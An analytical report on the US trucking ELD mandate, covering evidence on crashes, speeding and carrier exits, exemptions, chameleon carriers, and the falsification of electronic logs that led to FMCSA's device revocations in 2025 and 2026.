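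The working paper also estimated that the mandate caused 2,290 to 3,266 additional crashes a year, as Land Line reports. That is roughly 3 or 4 percent of the crashes in the data. In the published article, Scott and colleagues conclude more cautiously that small firms' crashes did not fall relative to large firms' and "may have increased".

FMCSA had forecast 1,844 fewer crashes a year. If that benefit had been spread evenly over all the carriers in the study, crashes would have fallen by about 2 percent, which could easily have gone unnoticed. If it had all come from carriers with 20 trucks or fewer, their crashes would have fallen by about 5 percent, but they instead rose by about 5 percent relative to those of larger carriers. A large early benefit among small carriers therefore looks unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

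FMCSA forecast that the mandate would reduce crashes, so it is fair to test that forecast, even though the paperwork savings alone exceeded the rule's cost. Some in the industry thought safety was the wrong test. FreightWaves' *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety* argues that the mandate's sole goal was to make drivers comply with the hours rules.

### The freight boom of 2018

The mandate took effect during an unusually strong freight market. By late March 2018, spot rates, the prices for single loads arranged at short notice, were 28 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2018). Analysts expected longer-term contract rates to rise by 12 percent that year, the most in more than a decade. Small carriers depend more on spot loads than large ones do, so they had more reason to take extra work and hurry through it.

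This gives a second explanation for the speeding. In the model of how drivers choose their speed, a driver who values an extra dollar the same at any income would speed up when the rate per mile rises, but not when an ELD takes away hours. A driver who values an extra dollar half as much when income doubles would speed up in response to the lost hours but not the higher rate. Both kinds of driver presumably exist, and speeding tickets can't be used to tell them apart.

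The timing of the increase is awkward for the idea that the mandate caused all of it. Owner-operators averaged 248 unsafe-driving violations a week in the first 35 weeks of 2017, according to the magazine article, and 268 over the full 50 weeks before the mandate, according to the working paper. If both averages come from the same counts, the last 15 weeks before the mandate must have averaged

(50 × 268 − 35 × 248) ÷ 15 ≈ 315

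The same calculation gives about 346 a week for January to March 2018, and the reported figure for the strict enforcement period that followed is 362. On these numbers, well over half of the increase came before the mandate took effect.

The mandate may still have caused some of that early rise, because carriers had to buy and install their devices before the deadline, and those that did so in the autumn would have lost hours then. Seasonal policing could also have contributed. But a tightening freight market would also produce a gradual climb that started months before 18 December.

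The team tried to account for the boom by adding the Cass freight index, a measure of shipment volumes, and the number of carriers registered with FMCSA. Neither changed their conclusion that crashes had not improved at small carriers relative to large ones. Overdrive complained that the study did not control for miles driven, and these measures are only rough substitutes. The Cass index is national, so it would miss a shift of freight from large carriers to small ones. The number of registered carriers doesn't measure how busy their trucks are.

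If small carriers' mileage grew by 5 percent more than large carriers' mileage, the relative rise in crashes in the table would disappear, and growth of that size is quite plausible in a boom. Extra mileage can't so easily explain a 35 percent relative rise in unsafe-driving violations. Either drivers or police must have behaved differently. The study therefore gives better evidence that small carriers' drivers took more risks than that they had more crashes per mile, but it can't cleanly separate the ELD's effect on those risks from the market's. Fortune reported that the ELD rules were themselves helping to push up freight prices, so the two causes were not entirely separate.

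Large and small carriers also differ in how long their drivers wait at warehouses. Many large carriers leave spare trailers with their customers, so a driver can drop one trailer, hook up another and leave. Drivers for small carriers that can't afford spare trailers have to wait while workers unload, which uses up more of their 14-hour limit. The team suggested making the hours rules more flexible to reduce that disadvantage. The difference is a problem for the comparison only if it changed in 2018, which could have happened if warehouses got busier and queues got longer.

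### Objections to the crash data

Critics also complained that the study counted every recordable crash, even when another driver had caused it. Balthrop and Scott had shown in separate work on FMCSA's crash preventability programme that counting only crashes that were the trucker's fault could mislead. The programme lets carriers ask the agency to disregard crashes they could not have prevented. Lockridge reports that carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of their 8,291 crashes (9.2 percent), while carriers with one truck disputed 23 of 15,935 (0.1 percent). An owner-operator who drives all day has no staff to file disputes. Using at-fault crashes made large firms look 25 percent safer relative to independent drivers, without predicting future crashes any better.

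Other critics wanted data on fatigue-related crashes, since those are the ones that ELDs should prevent. Balthrop replied that these are hard to measure and that crashes in general depend on road conditions, congestion and other drivers. Traffic violations are a less noisy sign of how truckers drive. This reply is reasonable about statistical noise, but it doesn't address changes in policing, which could bias the violation data without affecting crashes.

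The share of crashes caused by fatigue also limits how much any logging device could achieve. Land Line cites estimates that tired drivers cause between 1.4 percent and just under 4 percent of truck crashes. If the upper figure is right, ELDs would have to prevent about half of those crashes to meet FMCSA's forecast. The true share may well be higher, because police can't test for tiredness as they can for alcohol, and few drivers will admit they fell asleep.

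The OOIDA Foundation, whose parent organisation had opposed the mandate, welcomed the study but warned that its results were preliminary. States can take months to finish reporting their data, so the 2018 counts may have been incomplete. That would make the rise in crashes look too small, unless reports about large carriers arrived later than those about small ones. The foundation also pointed out that federal records don't show which carriers were exempt. There were many exemptions, and an analyst quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking listed one for film production and a temporary one for UPS, with more applications pending. Counting exempt carriers as if they had installed ELDs would make the mandate's effects, good or bad, look weaker.

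### Did speeding really increase?

Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding, but not the findings on crashes, as soon as the working paper came out. He told CCJ, a trucking magazine, that speeding violations across the industry had fallen dramatically in the eight months after 1 April 2018, compared with the eight months before. He said that carriers often buy an ELD together with software that reports a truck's speed to the office, and that drivers slow down when the office can see it.

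The explanation is plausible for a company driver. An owner-operator has no office to report to, so the same technology could slow down employees and leave independent drivers hurrying. But this difference does not reconcile the two sets of data, because the working paper found more unsafe driving at carriers of every size.

The dates may explain some of the disagreement. Bryan's "before" period includes the first three and a half months of the mandate, as well as the autumn of 2017, when owner-operators' violations seem to have already risen. It also runs from August to March, while the "after" period runs from April to November, so the seasons don't match. Bryan didn't say how large the decline was or separate small carriers from large ones. Scott and colleagues matched the seasons and used a comparison group, so their result deserves more weight, but a dramatic decline in the industry's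 total would be hard to reconcile with it.

There is other evidence that truck drivers take more risks when they expect less enforcement. Liang (2023), in *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?*, found that a truck's accident rate rises sharply just after a roadside inspection. Officers rarely inspect the same truck twice in quick succession, so for a while the driver can speed and put off maintenance with little fear of another check. Liang estimates that this adds 1,803 accidents a year, close to the number FMCSA expected ELDs to prevent. An ELD does not create such a gap in enforcement, since it records every day. But if drivers respond to the odds of inspection, it is more plausible that they would also respond to a loss of paid hours.

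In an OOIDA Foundation survey described by Land Line, 78 percent of members said they felt more pressure to drive when they thought it better to stop, and 69 percent felt more pressure to drive in unsafe conditions. OOIDA's members had fought the mandate, so these percentages are probably higher than they would be among all truckers.

### Trucks that had recorders before the mandate

The best results for electronic logs come from carriers that chose to use them. FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014) used records that researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute collected from 11 carriers for 2008 to 2012. The trucks drove 15.6 billion miles and had 82,943 crashes. Unlike the data in the later study of the mandate, these records included each truck's mileage and whether it had a recorder.

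The researchers modelled the number of crashes per mile as

ln(crash rate) = β₀ + β₁ × recorder + adjustments

where "recorder" is 1 for a truck that has one and 0 otherwise. The adjustments cover the year, the carrier, other safety equipment and, in most versions, the type of route. The ratio of the two crash rates is then e raised to the power β₁, so a ratio of 0.88 means 12 percent fewer crashes per mile.

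That was the result for all crashes, but for crashes that the carrier considered preventable by its own driver, the reduction was 5 percent. Trucks with recorders also had 53 percent fewer violations of the driving limits and 49 percent fewer paperwork violations. FMCSA concluded in its report that the devices had a clear safety benefit.

The data on more serious crashes do not support that conclusion. For federally recordable crashes, the type that Scott and colleagues counted, the ratio was 0.99 (95 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.06), so the best estimate was a 1 percent reduction. The report attributes this result to a lack of data, but there were 8,926 such crashes, enough to make a reduction of more than 8 percent unlikely. The interval includes a 2 percent reduction, similar to FMCSA's later forecast, but it also includes no change and a small increase in crashes.

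The ratio for fatigue-related crashes was also 0.99, with a much wider interval of 0.80 to 1.22. The researchers did not know how long drivers had slept or driven, so they probably missed many of these crashes. The device is supposed to work by preventing fatigue, so it is still odd that the clearest improvement was in total crashes, which included many minor collisions. This makes it more likely that trucks with recorders differed from those without them in some other way.

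The results also varied enormously from one carrier to another. These are the crash rates, before adjustment, at the six carriers that used recorders for their drivers' logs:

| Carrier | Crashes per million miles without recorder | With recorder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.18 | 4.57 | +9% |
| B | 3.23 | 1.78 | −45% |
| C | 7.85 | 5.29 | −33% |
| I | 5.98 | 6.48 | +8% |
| J | 3.73 | 6.72 | +80% |
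| L | 1.96 | 1.92 | −2% |

Half of the carriers had higher crash rates in the trucks with recorders. Carrier C had about 41 percent of the study's crashes, so its large improvement strongly influenced the average. The recorders' effect probably varied between firms, since crash rates were 45 percent lower with them at one firm and 80 percent higher at another.

Only Carrier B had a clean before-and-after comparison, and its adjusted recordable crash rate fell by 55 percent. But while installing the recorders, it also put more effort into software that predicts risk, and truck crashes were falling nationally. The researchers warned against attributing the drop to the recorders.

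Selection is a problem throughout, because each carrier decides when to buy recorders and which trucks get them first. The researchers left out a twelfth carrier because it tended to put recorders in the trucks of new drivers, who crash more often. If another carrier had started with its best drivers or newest trucks, the recorders would have looked more effective than they were. Adjusting for differences between carriers would not have fixed this, because the carrier would have been choosing among its own drivers and trucks.

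OOIDA's *Review of FMCSAs Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits* (2018) stresses that the study acknowledged its sample was skewed towards large for-hire carriers. "Skewed" understates the problem, because all six carriers in the table had more than 1,000 trucks. The study offers no direct evidence on owner-operators, whose logs the mandate changed most and who have no safety department to follow up on the data. If recorders did help these six firms, it may have been by giving managers information that a one-truck business would never use.

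The report compares its results with a 2009 study by Cantor and colleagues, who combined a survey of carriers with crash records and estimated that universal use of electronic logs would cut hours violations by 12.4 percent and crashes by 15.6 percent. Those figures are hard to explain through fatigue alone, since breaches of the hours rules cause only some crashes. Carriers that adopted electronic logs early were probably better run in general, and the mandate could not make other carriers adopt the same management practices along with the device.

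### Deaths

Elking (2022), in *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring*, used a difference-in-differences method to compare deaths, rather than crashes, in the years before and after the mandate. The mandate did not reduce deaths and may have raised the fatality rate, which agrees with the findings of Scott and colleagues. Deaths are a useful measure because the count does not depend on how many tickets the police write.

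FMCSA expected ELDs to save 26 lives a year, while large trucks are involved in more than 4,000 fatal crashes each year. Even if the forecast were exactly right, the change would be well under 1 percent, too small to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation. Elking's failure to find a benefit is therefore weak evidence against the forecast. A measurable increase in crashes would be more informative, but other changes in 2018 could also explain it.

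National figures do not show whether electronic logs made trucking safer. In 2023, large trucks were involved in 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 1.6 for passenger vehicles, according to *Large trucks*, a fact page from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Trucks do more of their driving on interstates, the safest roads, so the lower rate is weak evidence of how safely truckers drive and no evidence of the effect of ELDs. According to FreightWaves, the government credited the mandate with better compliance in a report to Congress, but said that "confounding factors" had made the effect on safety hard to assess.

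## Did small carriers quit, re-register or switch to exempt trucks?

Before the mandate, many independent truckers said they would leave the business rather than use an ELD. The number of small carriers grew during 2018, so most evidently stayed. The mandate probably pushed some people out, but record freight rates make it hard to tell how many, and there seems to be no published econometric estimate. The mandate also gave drivers a reason to switch to older trucks, which were exempt, but there is no good evidence on how many did. Carriers that close and register again under a new name were a problem long before ELDs.

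### Threats to quit

When FMCSA proposed the rule in 2014, about 70 percent of independent owner-operators told Overdrive they would retire or find other work rather than drive with an ELD. So did 52 percent of company drivers and leased owner-operators, who own a truck but haul under a larger carrier's registration. Dills's *ELDs' capacity squeeze assumption no. 2* puts the early figure for independents as high as 71 percent. By June 2017, that share had fallen to 26 percent. About two months later, DAT, which runs online load boards where carriers find freight, asked its users a similar question. Most respondents were owner-operators and small carriers, and 30 percent said they would leave, according to DAT's Pat Pitz.

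Dills calculated that if a quarter of owner-operators had quit, the industry would have lost about 60,000 trucks, or 5 percent of the heavy trucks that haul freight for hire. Ken Harper of DAT warned that anyone who drew firm conclusions from such polls was "playing with fire". In 2014 the rule was still a proposal, and threatening to quit was a way to argue against it. The later drop in such threats suggests that many of the early answers were protests, although different readers may have answered each poll.

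Counts of working carriers rose. *New bill would require study of driver loss* (Dills, 2018) reports that officers inspected trucks from about 1.4 percent more independent owner-operators in the first quarter of 2018 than a year earlier. Pitz writes that the number of active carriers on DAT's load boards grew faster after the mandate than before it, and the number of operating authorities (federal permits to haul freight for hire) rose steadily through 2018.

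All of these counts have weaknesses. A carrier appears in the inspection data only if an officer stops one of its trucks, which is more likely the more miles its trucks drive. The first quarter of 2018 fell within the grace period, when a driver without an ELD could keep working. Carriers may have joined the load boards because spot loads paid well, and DAT, which sells access to load boards, had an interest in reporting growth. The number of authorities rises when a leased driver sets up independently and can fall when an independent driver goes to work for a large carrier, even though neither has entered or left trucking.

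The counts still rule out an exodus on the scale the polls suggested. If 26 of every 100 independents had quit by early 2018, about 27 new ones would have had to start within a year to produce growth of 1.4 percent, in addition to those replacing ordinary retirements and failures. But a loss of two or three in 100 would easily fit the counts.

### What high freight rates may have hidden

In January 2018 the average spot rate for van freight, which travels in ordinary enclosed trailers, was $2.24 a mile, compared with $1.67 a year earlier. Pitz reports that it reached a record $2.31 in June and was back to $2.08 by December. Take the driver from the earlier example, who covered 750 miles a day with a falsified paper log and 660 miles with an ELD at the same speed. If every mile earned the average rate, the driver's daily revenue before fuel and other costs would have been:

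| Month and type of log | Rate per mile | Miles a day | Revenue a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017, falsified paper log | $1.67 | 750 | $1,253 |
| January 2018, ELD | $2.24 | 660 | $1,478 |
| June 2018, ELD | $2.31 | 660 | $1,525 |
| December 2018, ELD | $2.08 | 660 | $1,373 |
| ELD, if rates had not risen | $1.67 | 660 | $1,102 |

The driver took in 18 percent more in January 2018 than a year earlier, despite driving 90 fewer miles a day. Without the rise in rates, revenue would have fallen by 12 percent. The break-even rate is about $1.90 a mile, and all the monthly averages Pitz gives for 2018 are above it. A driver who had planned to quit over lost hours had a good financial reason to wait.

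The causes of the boom determine how much carrier exit it concealed. Pitz lists a strong economy, holiday freight, rebuilding after hurricanes Harvey and Irma, and uncertainty about ELDs. The first three would have raised rates anyway, so they could only postpone the mandate's effect. But if ELDs stopped drivers from working illegal hours, they also made trucks scarcer and raised rates. This part of the increase would last longer and compensate the carriers that stayed. Those that had always obeyed the limits would gain most, because they would get the higher rate without losing any miles.

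The share of carriers that attributed higher rates to ELDs fell from 71 percent in March 2018 to 48 percent in a later survey, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. In the later survey, 34 percent said they had expanded their fleets since the mandate, but the survey could not include carriers that had already closed.

Analysts at FTR, a freight forecasting firm, told Heavy Duty Trucking that the mandate's true effect might not be clear until rates fell considerably. Pitz also expected that some of those who had been close to quitting might leave when rates fell. If booms keep weak firms in business, a count of closures during a boom will understate how many firms a new cost would eventually close.

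Many other things had changed by the time rates had gone through further cycles. FMCSA granted 109,340 new carrier authorities in 2021, 84 percent more than in 2020, according to FreightWaves' *Chameleon carriers pose threat to nation's roadways*, so the ELD requirement was not keeping newcomers out in large numbers. More recently, FleetOwner's *Large fleet closings dominate the news* described small fleets as resilient in a weak market, partly because their overheads are low, but warned that stricter ELD enforcement and licensing changes had raised their risk of closing. Exits may come when the authorities enforce the rule more strictly, but the licensing changes or the weak market could explain them just as well.

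A proper estimate would compare closures among carriers that had to install ELDs with closures among similar carriers that did not. That is difficult because federal records don't identify exempt carriers. Ordinary turnover would also hide a small effect. According to the economist Stephen Burks, carriers opening, closing, growing and shrinking reshuffled about 27.6 percent of trucking jobs from 1995 through 2019, evidently as a yearly average.

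Evidence on driver turnover is also weak. Dills reports that in a survey of customers by Coretex, which sells ELDs, 33 percent of fleet operators said strict compliance with the hours rules had made drivers harder to keep. But a driver who leaves one fleet may join another. In June 2018 Representative Kevin Cramer introduced a bill that would have required the government to study how many drivers had stopped driving because of ELDs, but it covered only employees and leased drivers, not independent owner-operators.

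### Why large fleets adopted early

The mandate meant less change for large carriers because most already used electronic logs. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that in a survey before the deadline, 81 percent of fleets with more than 250 trucks had finished installing ELDs, compared with 33 percent of small carriers.

*Electronic Logging Device Compliance of Small and Medium Size Motor Carriers* (Miller, Bolumole and Schwieterman, 2020) used weekly surveys from September to December 2017 to study which of 3,910 smaller carriers complied early. The surveys counted a carrier as compliant if it had installed ELDs or begun to. Larger carriers and those that operated over wider areas were more likely to comply early. The researchers argue that these firms find it harder to keep track of their drivers, so ELDs are more useful to them as a management tool. Small firms may also lack the money for ELDs,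 and some wrongly believed that the devices would alert the police to violations.

The effect of carrier size shrank as the deadline approached. This suggests that many of the smallest carriers were putting off an unwelcome purchase rather than planning to close, although the survey could not reach firms that had already closed. FMCSA estimated the average cost of compliance at $495 per truck per year, less than half a day's revenue for the driver in the table, even at the old rate. If carriers did quit for financial reasons, lost driving hours were probably a much bigger factor than the cost of the equipment.

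Monitoring can also reduce the number of owner-operators without driving anyone out of trucking. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, studied on-board computers, which recorded how a truck was running and in some versions transmitted its location. A driver who owns the truck pays for wear and tear, so has a reason to drive steadily. An employee may prefer to drive fast and then take a long break, and before on-board computers the carrier had no good way to detect this if the load arrived on time. Hiring an owner-operator avoided that problem but created another, because an owner can refuse the return load the dispatcher has found. On-board computers let carriers check how employees drove, which removed a major advantage of using owner-operators but did not make them any less free to refuse loads.

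Baker and Hubbard used census surveys of trucks from 1987, when almost none had these computers, and 1992. Over those five years, owner-operators' share of tractor-trailers fell from 14.6 to 10.1 percent. The researchers divided the market into narrow segments, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans by trucks based in California, and estimated

change in ln(company drivers' share ÷ owner-operators' share) = δ × change in computer use + adjustments

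A positive δ means that company drivers replaced owner-operators most where computers spread fastest. The main estimate was 0.532, which would account for slightly more than a quarter of the decline in owner-operators. But carriers might have bought computers in segments that were moving towards company drivers anyway, so Baker and Hubbard also predicted computer use from the type of cargo. Carriers of petroleum, for example, had separate reasons to record how trucks operated. Using this method, they attributed about half of the decline to computers.

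These estimates are open to doubt. The main estimate used only the 426 of 3,676 segments that had both company drivers and owner-operators in both years. A simpler model that included every segment found an effect close to zero. Baker and Hubbard answer that segments with no owner-operators at the start could not lose any, which pulls that result towards zero. Their fuel data also support the explanation, because the difference in fuel economy between trucks with and without computers was larger for company drivers than for owner-operators.

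The carriers in Baker and Hubbard's data chose to buy the computers and could use them to manage employees, whereas the mandate put devices in the trucks of people who work alone. The mandate may have made it easier for small firms to hire drivers, which would gradually turn some owner-operators into employees, but there is no direct evidence of this. Large fleets adopted the devices early mainly because they were useful to managers, and the mandate did not cause that adoption.

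### Older trucks and other exemptions

An ELD has to connect to the engine's control module, which could cost as much as $10,000 on engines from before model year 2000, according to FreightWaves' *ELD "clarification" will hold down costs for some truckers*. The rule exempted older trucks for this reason. FMCSA later clarified that the exemption depends on the age of the engine, not the year on the truck's registration, so a 2007 truck with a 1997 engine was exempt. This helped owners of "glider kits", new truck bodies that usually have older engines.

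Drivers of exempt trucks must still obey the hours limits, but they can keep paper logs. An owner-operator who wanted to keep driving 12.5 hours a day could buy an older truck, which is legal, and continue falsifying the log. The illegal driving would then shift to a vehicle that doesn't record it.

Some drivers considered switching to an exempt truck. In the June 2017 poll, 26 percent planned to leave, or 37 percent when Dills included those who would quit only if they couldn't find a suitable truck with a pre-2000 engine. The extra 11 percentage points would amount to about 26,000 of the 240,000 owner-operators that Overdrive estimated were in business. But far fewer people quit than said they would, so the number who bought older trucks may also have been much smaller.

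No study of prices, registrations or mileage seems to isolate a shift to older trucks caused by the mandate. Higher prices for older trucks would not be enough to show one, because they could have other causes. FreightWaves notes that owner-operators already liked glider kits because older engines avoid the cost and complexity of modern emissions controls. A freight boom also makes every working truck more valuable. A convincing study might compare trucks with 1999 engines and trucks with 2000 engines, which are almost the same age, though only the 1999 engines are exempt. If the mandate created extra demand for exempt trucks, the price gap between the two groups should have widened as the deadline approached.

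In September 2022 FMCSA asked whether it should end the exemption for older engines. Land Line's *Where's the safety benefit?* (2023) reports that safety groups and the Truckload Carriers Association wanted wider use of ELDs, while OOIDA replied that it knew of no research showing that exempt trucks were less safe. The lack of research is weak support for the exemption, because hardly anyone can identify exempt trucks in the data. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents inspectors and supports the mandate, also opposed extending it to rebuilt engines and glider kits. It argued that officers would struggle to check an engine's date of manufacture at the roadside. Officers already have this problem because drivers need not carry proof of the engine's age, so a driver with a newer engine might be able to claim the exemption falsely.

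The other main exemptions depend on the type of work. Drivers who stay within 150 air miles (about 173 ordinary miles) of their base and finish within 14 hours don't have to keep a daily log, so they don't need an ELD. Their carriers record their working times instead. Drivers who need a log on no more than 8 days in any 30 can keep it on paper. Local delivery drivers, construction drivers and drivers who make one long trip a week can often use these exemptions.

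A long-distance trucker could qualify for the short-haul exemption only by giving up most long trips. If the mandate persuaded some to do that, safety might improve, because they would have given up much of the work that tempts drivers to exceed the hours limits. Counting exempt drivers over time would not measure how many switched, because in 2020 FMCSA widened the exemption beyond its previous limits of 100 air miles and 12 hours. Many drivers became exempt that year without changing their work.

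### Carriers that reappear under a new name

A carrier with a bad safety record can close, register as a new company and continue with the same trucks and drivers. The industry calls these chameleon carriers. Re-registering is a form of evasion, because the dangerous activity continues while its record disappears. It also distorts carrier counts, which can show one exit and one entry when only the name has changed.

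Five years before the mandate, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated how many carriers were re-registering to hide their records. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) counted new applicants whose registration details matched those of an earlier carrier with a motive to hide, such as a history of violations. It found 759 in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. FreightWaves gives a slightly lower figure for 2010, 1,082 of 65,631 new carriers, or 1.7 percent.

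Of the applicants that GAO flagged, 18 percent were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants. Crashes involving the flagged applicants killed 217 people and injured 3,561 from 2005 through 2010, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. The crash percentages do not adjust for mileage, and a re-registered firm that already has trucks and customers probably drives more in its first years than a truly new firm. Overdrive's *Chameleon carriers* cites more recent figures from the data firm CAB showing that chameleons are four times as likely to crash as other carriers.

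GAO's method can flag innocent firms, such as a family business that has reorganised, and it can miss a chameleon carrier that registers with entirely new details. FMCSA had no total count of chameleons, because it would have had to investigate tens of thousands of applicants a year and take some through a legal process. At the time, it screened only bus companies and household movers, which made up 2 percent of applicants. It extended the screening to freight carriers in February 2016, almost two years before the ELD mandate took effect.

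The mandate therefore did not create chameleon carriers, and there is no good evidence that it made them more common. Electronic logs make some violations harder to hide, which gives an offender more reason to abandon its record, but hours violations also fell, which left fewer bad records to abandon. An ELD could not stop a carrier from changing its name, because it attaches the driver's hours to whatever company is registered at the time.

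Until 2026, a carrier could register with little more than an email address, a name and a physical address, according to *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The department estimated that several thousand suspicious registration numbers were linked to fraudulent carriers. On 19 May 2026 it launched Motus, a new system that checks applicants' government identity documents, scans their faces and verifies that their businesses exist. About 800,000 existing registrants must also pass the identity check, according to *FMCSA readies launch of new motor carrier registration system* (Cannon, 2026).

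Motus's checks should make it harder for one person to register repeatedly under invented names, but the department was too optimistic in promising that the system would "stop fraud dead in its tracks". The checks may not catch an owner who persuades a relative or employee to register a real company with a real identity document. Overdrive notes that some chameleons also take over an existing registration number to avoid looking new. To catch such cases, FMCSA would have to find out who controls the company. Matching trucks, addresses and drivers would help more with that than another face scan.

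Investigators were still dealing with fraud six months after Motus launched. *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) lists reincarnated carriers, fraudulent registrations and falsified inspection records among the problems in those cases. Some of the conduct may predate Motus, so the cases are weak evidence of whether the system works.

Congress has been considering two bills, which *Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) compared in late October. The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary immediately deactivate certain registration numbers, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026). The SAFE Act would require a new screening tool, an audit of that tool after two years, and an updated GAO study of how common chameleon carriers are, The Trucker reports.

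## How were electronic logs falsified?

Drivers falsified paper logs themselves. ELDs made that harder, so drivers who wanted to keep exceeding the hours limits increasingly needed help from the carrier or the device's supplier. By 2025 inspectors were finding logs that someone in an office had rewritten without leaving a trace. This is evasion, because the illegal driving continues and only its record changes. Nobody knows how common it is, because a well-falsified log looks like a legal one.

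### From false entries to rewritten records

The simplest methods resemble those used with paper logbooks. A trucker may drive without logging in to the device, or misuse its setting for personal trips. According to Lockridge (2026), in *CVSA Issues New Inspection Guidance on ELD Tampering, False Logs*, inspectors usually find these violations easier to detect and can often work out how much rest the driver really had. Some operators also run two ELDs, much as some truckers used to keep a second paper logbook under the seat, according to Overdrive's *'White label' ELD cheater network uncovered in NMFTA research*.

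Other schemes use a "ghost driver", a co-driver who doesn't exist. Two drivers who share a truck can legally keep it moving for longer than one, because each can rest while the other drives, so a carrier can hide one driver's extra hours by crediting them to the ghost driver. *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025) describes how the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found this at Triton Logistics after a 2022 crash between a truck and a bus. The ELD data listed a co-driver on the day of the crash, but investigators found no evidence of one. The truck's driver told them that anyone who ran out of hours was supposed to stop and phone the company, whose staff would log in a different driver. FMCSA later found other cases.

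Logs can also be rewritten to remove driving altogether, whereas at Triton the device recorded the driving but attributed some of it to the wrong person. The rule requires devices to prevent such rewriting, but whether they do depends on the supplier's software. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA) described one case in a 2026 bulletin. A log showed a driver off duty in Tolleson, Arizona, from 9 p.m. on 10 August 2024, but a fuel receipt showed the same driver in Strafford, Missouri, about 1,300 miles away, on 11 August. Someone had shifted the log by three days, which hid almost 21 hours of driving, or nearly two full days at the legal limit.

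The inspector used a receipt to catch this driver, as officers had used toll receipts when logs were kept on paper. But in Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification*, Jeremy Disbrow, a roadside inspection specialist at CVSA, said that in many cases the supplier also alters shipping papers and other documents to match the false log. This weakens FMCSA's answer to OOIDA during the rulemaking, which pointed to supporting documents as a check on false entries. The documents are a good check only if someone outside the carrier and its supplier, such as a toll operator, holds a copy.

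Falsification can be very profitable. Disbrow told Transport Topics (*CVSA to Enforce New ELD‑Tampering Out‑of‑Service Rule April 1*) that drivers often report working 19 hours a day or more, sometimes because their carrier forces them to. Zach Meiborg, who runs a trucking company in Illinois, estimated that carriers that break the hours rules can operate for as much as 50 cents a mile less than their competitors. For a truck that covers 660 miles a day, that would save $330 a day. FMCSA estimated the average cost of complying with the mandate at $495 a year. Meiborg competes with these carriers and may well exaggerate their advantage, but even a tenth of that saving would cover a year's compliance costs in 15 working days.

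Overdrive's *ELD tampering* (2025) reports that by July 2025 sales agents were phoning carriers to offer "ELD editing", so carriers didn't necessarily have to look for a dishonest supplier. In Yang's model of smuggling, the fixed cost of a new method deters people who have little to gain from it. A service that anyone can order by phone has a low fixed cost, so it could attract carriers that would never have set up their own scheme.

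### Why self-certification let dishonest suppliers in

FMCSA relied on self-certification for ELDs, with no outside test. A supplier declared that its device met the technical standard, and the agency added it to a public register from which carriers had to choose. Brandon Wiseman of TruckSafe Consulting, whom Lockridge quotes, notes that FMCSA historically did not test the devices, validate their software or inspect their hardware before listing them.

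Self-certification can work when customers want the product to meet the standard. Someone who buys an inaccurate kitchen scale, for example, complains or switches brands. But a carrier that wants to break the hours limits benefits when its ELD fails to record violations, and the supplier keeps a customer, so neither has a reason to report the problem. Inspectors, other road users and honest competitors would object, but they can't see how the supplier edits its records.

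By late 2025 the US register had grown to more than 1,000 devices, while Canada's had 113. Canada requires an outside body to test each device. The length of the US list makes the register harder to police, but it is not in itself evidence of fraud, because the United States has a much larger trucking industry and would have more devices under any system. Disbrow says most suppliers work hard to meet the standard.

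### The removals of 12 November 2026

FMCSA revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80 percent more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). Overdrive's *ELD registry cleanup* later counted 90 since January 2025. On 12 November 2026 the agency removed 133 devices from the register, its largest removal at one time. It revoked 121, and suppliers voluntarily withdrew the other 12.

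FMCSA alleged that some suppliers let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods while the truck was on the road (Lockridge, 2026, *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform*). It also alleged that some uploaded false logs during roadside inspections and that others produced logs in which trucks travelled at up to 130 mph.

The impossible speeds probably come from attempts to hide driving hours without changing the recorded route. A 520-mile trip at 65 mph takes eight hours. If the log keeps the true start and end locations but shows only four hours of driving, the truck appears to have averaged 130 mph. An inspector or a simple program can catch this by dividing miles by hours. A supplier that also changes the locations and dates, as in the Arizona case, avoids this mistake, so the frauds that are easiest to describe may also be the crudest.

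A supplier can lose its listing because it has gone out of business or its website no longer works, so the number of removals does not measure how many products were fraudulent. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) says only that the suppliers failed to meet federal requirements, and FMCSA gave no specific reasons in earlier rounds. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Removes More Than a Dozen ELDs From Registered List*, a supplier that corrects the faults can get its device back on the list.

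Revocation also burdens honest customers. Carriers have 60 days to replace a revoked device, after which their drivers risk being ordered off the road. When FMCSA revoked nine devices in February 2026, the carriers using them had to go back to paper logs until they installed replacements. A carrier that had paid for false electronic records could therefore legally use paper logs, which are the easiest to falsify, for up to 60 days.

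### One product under many names

Revoking a device's registration does little if its supplier can sell the same product under another name. Meiborg says that when suppliers lose their registration, they copy their code and start a new company the following week. CVSA's Disbrow says suppliers often start again under a new name, as some carriers do.

The National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA), a trade group that issues identification codes to carriers, used AI to compare the documents that suppliers had submitted to FMCSA. It concluded that about 75 percent of registered ELDs were "white label" products, which share the same core technology but carry different brand names. Joe Ohr, the association's chief operating officer, told Overdrive that some companies had more than 100 identical devices on the register.

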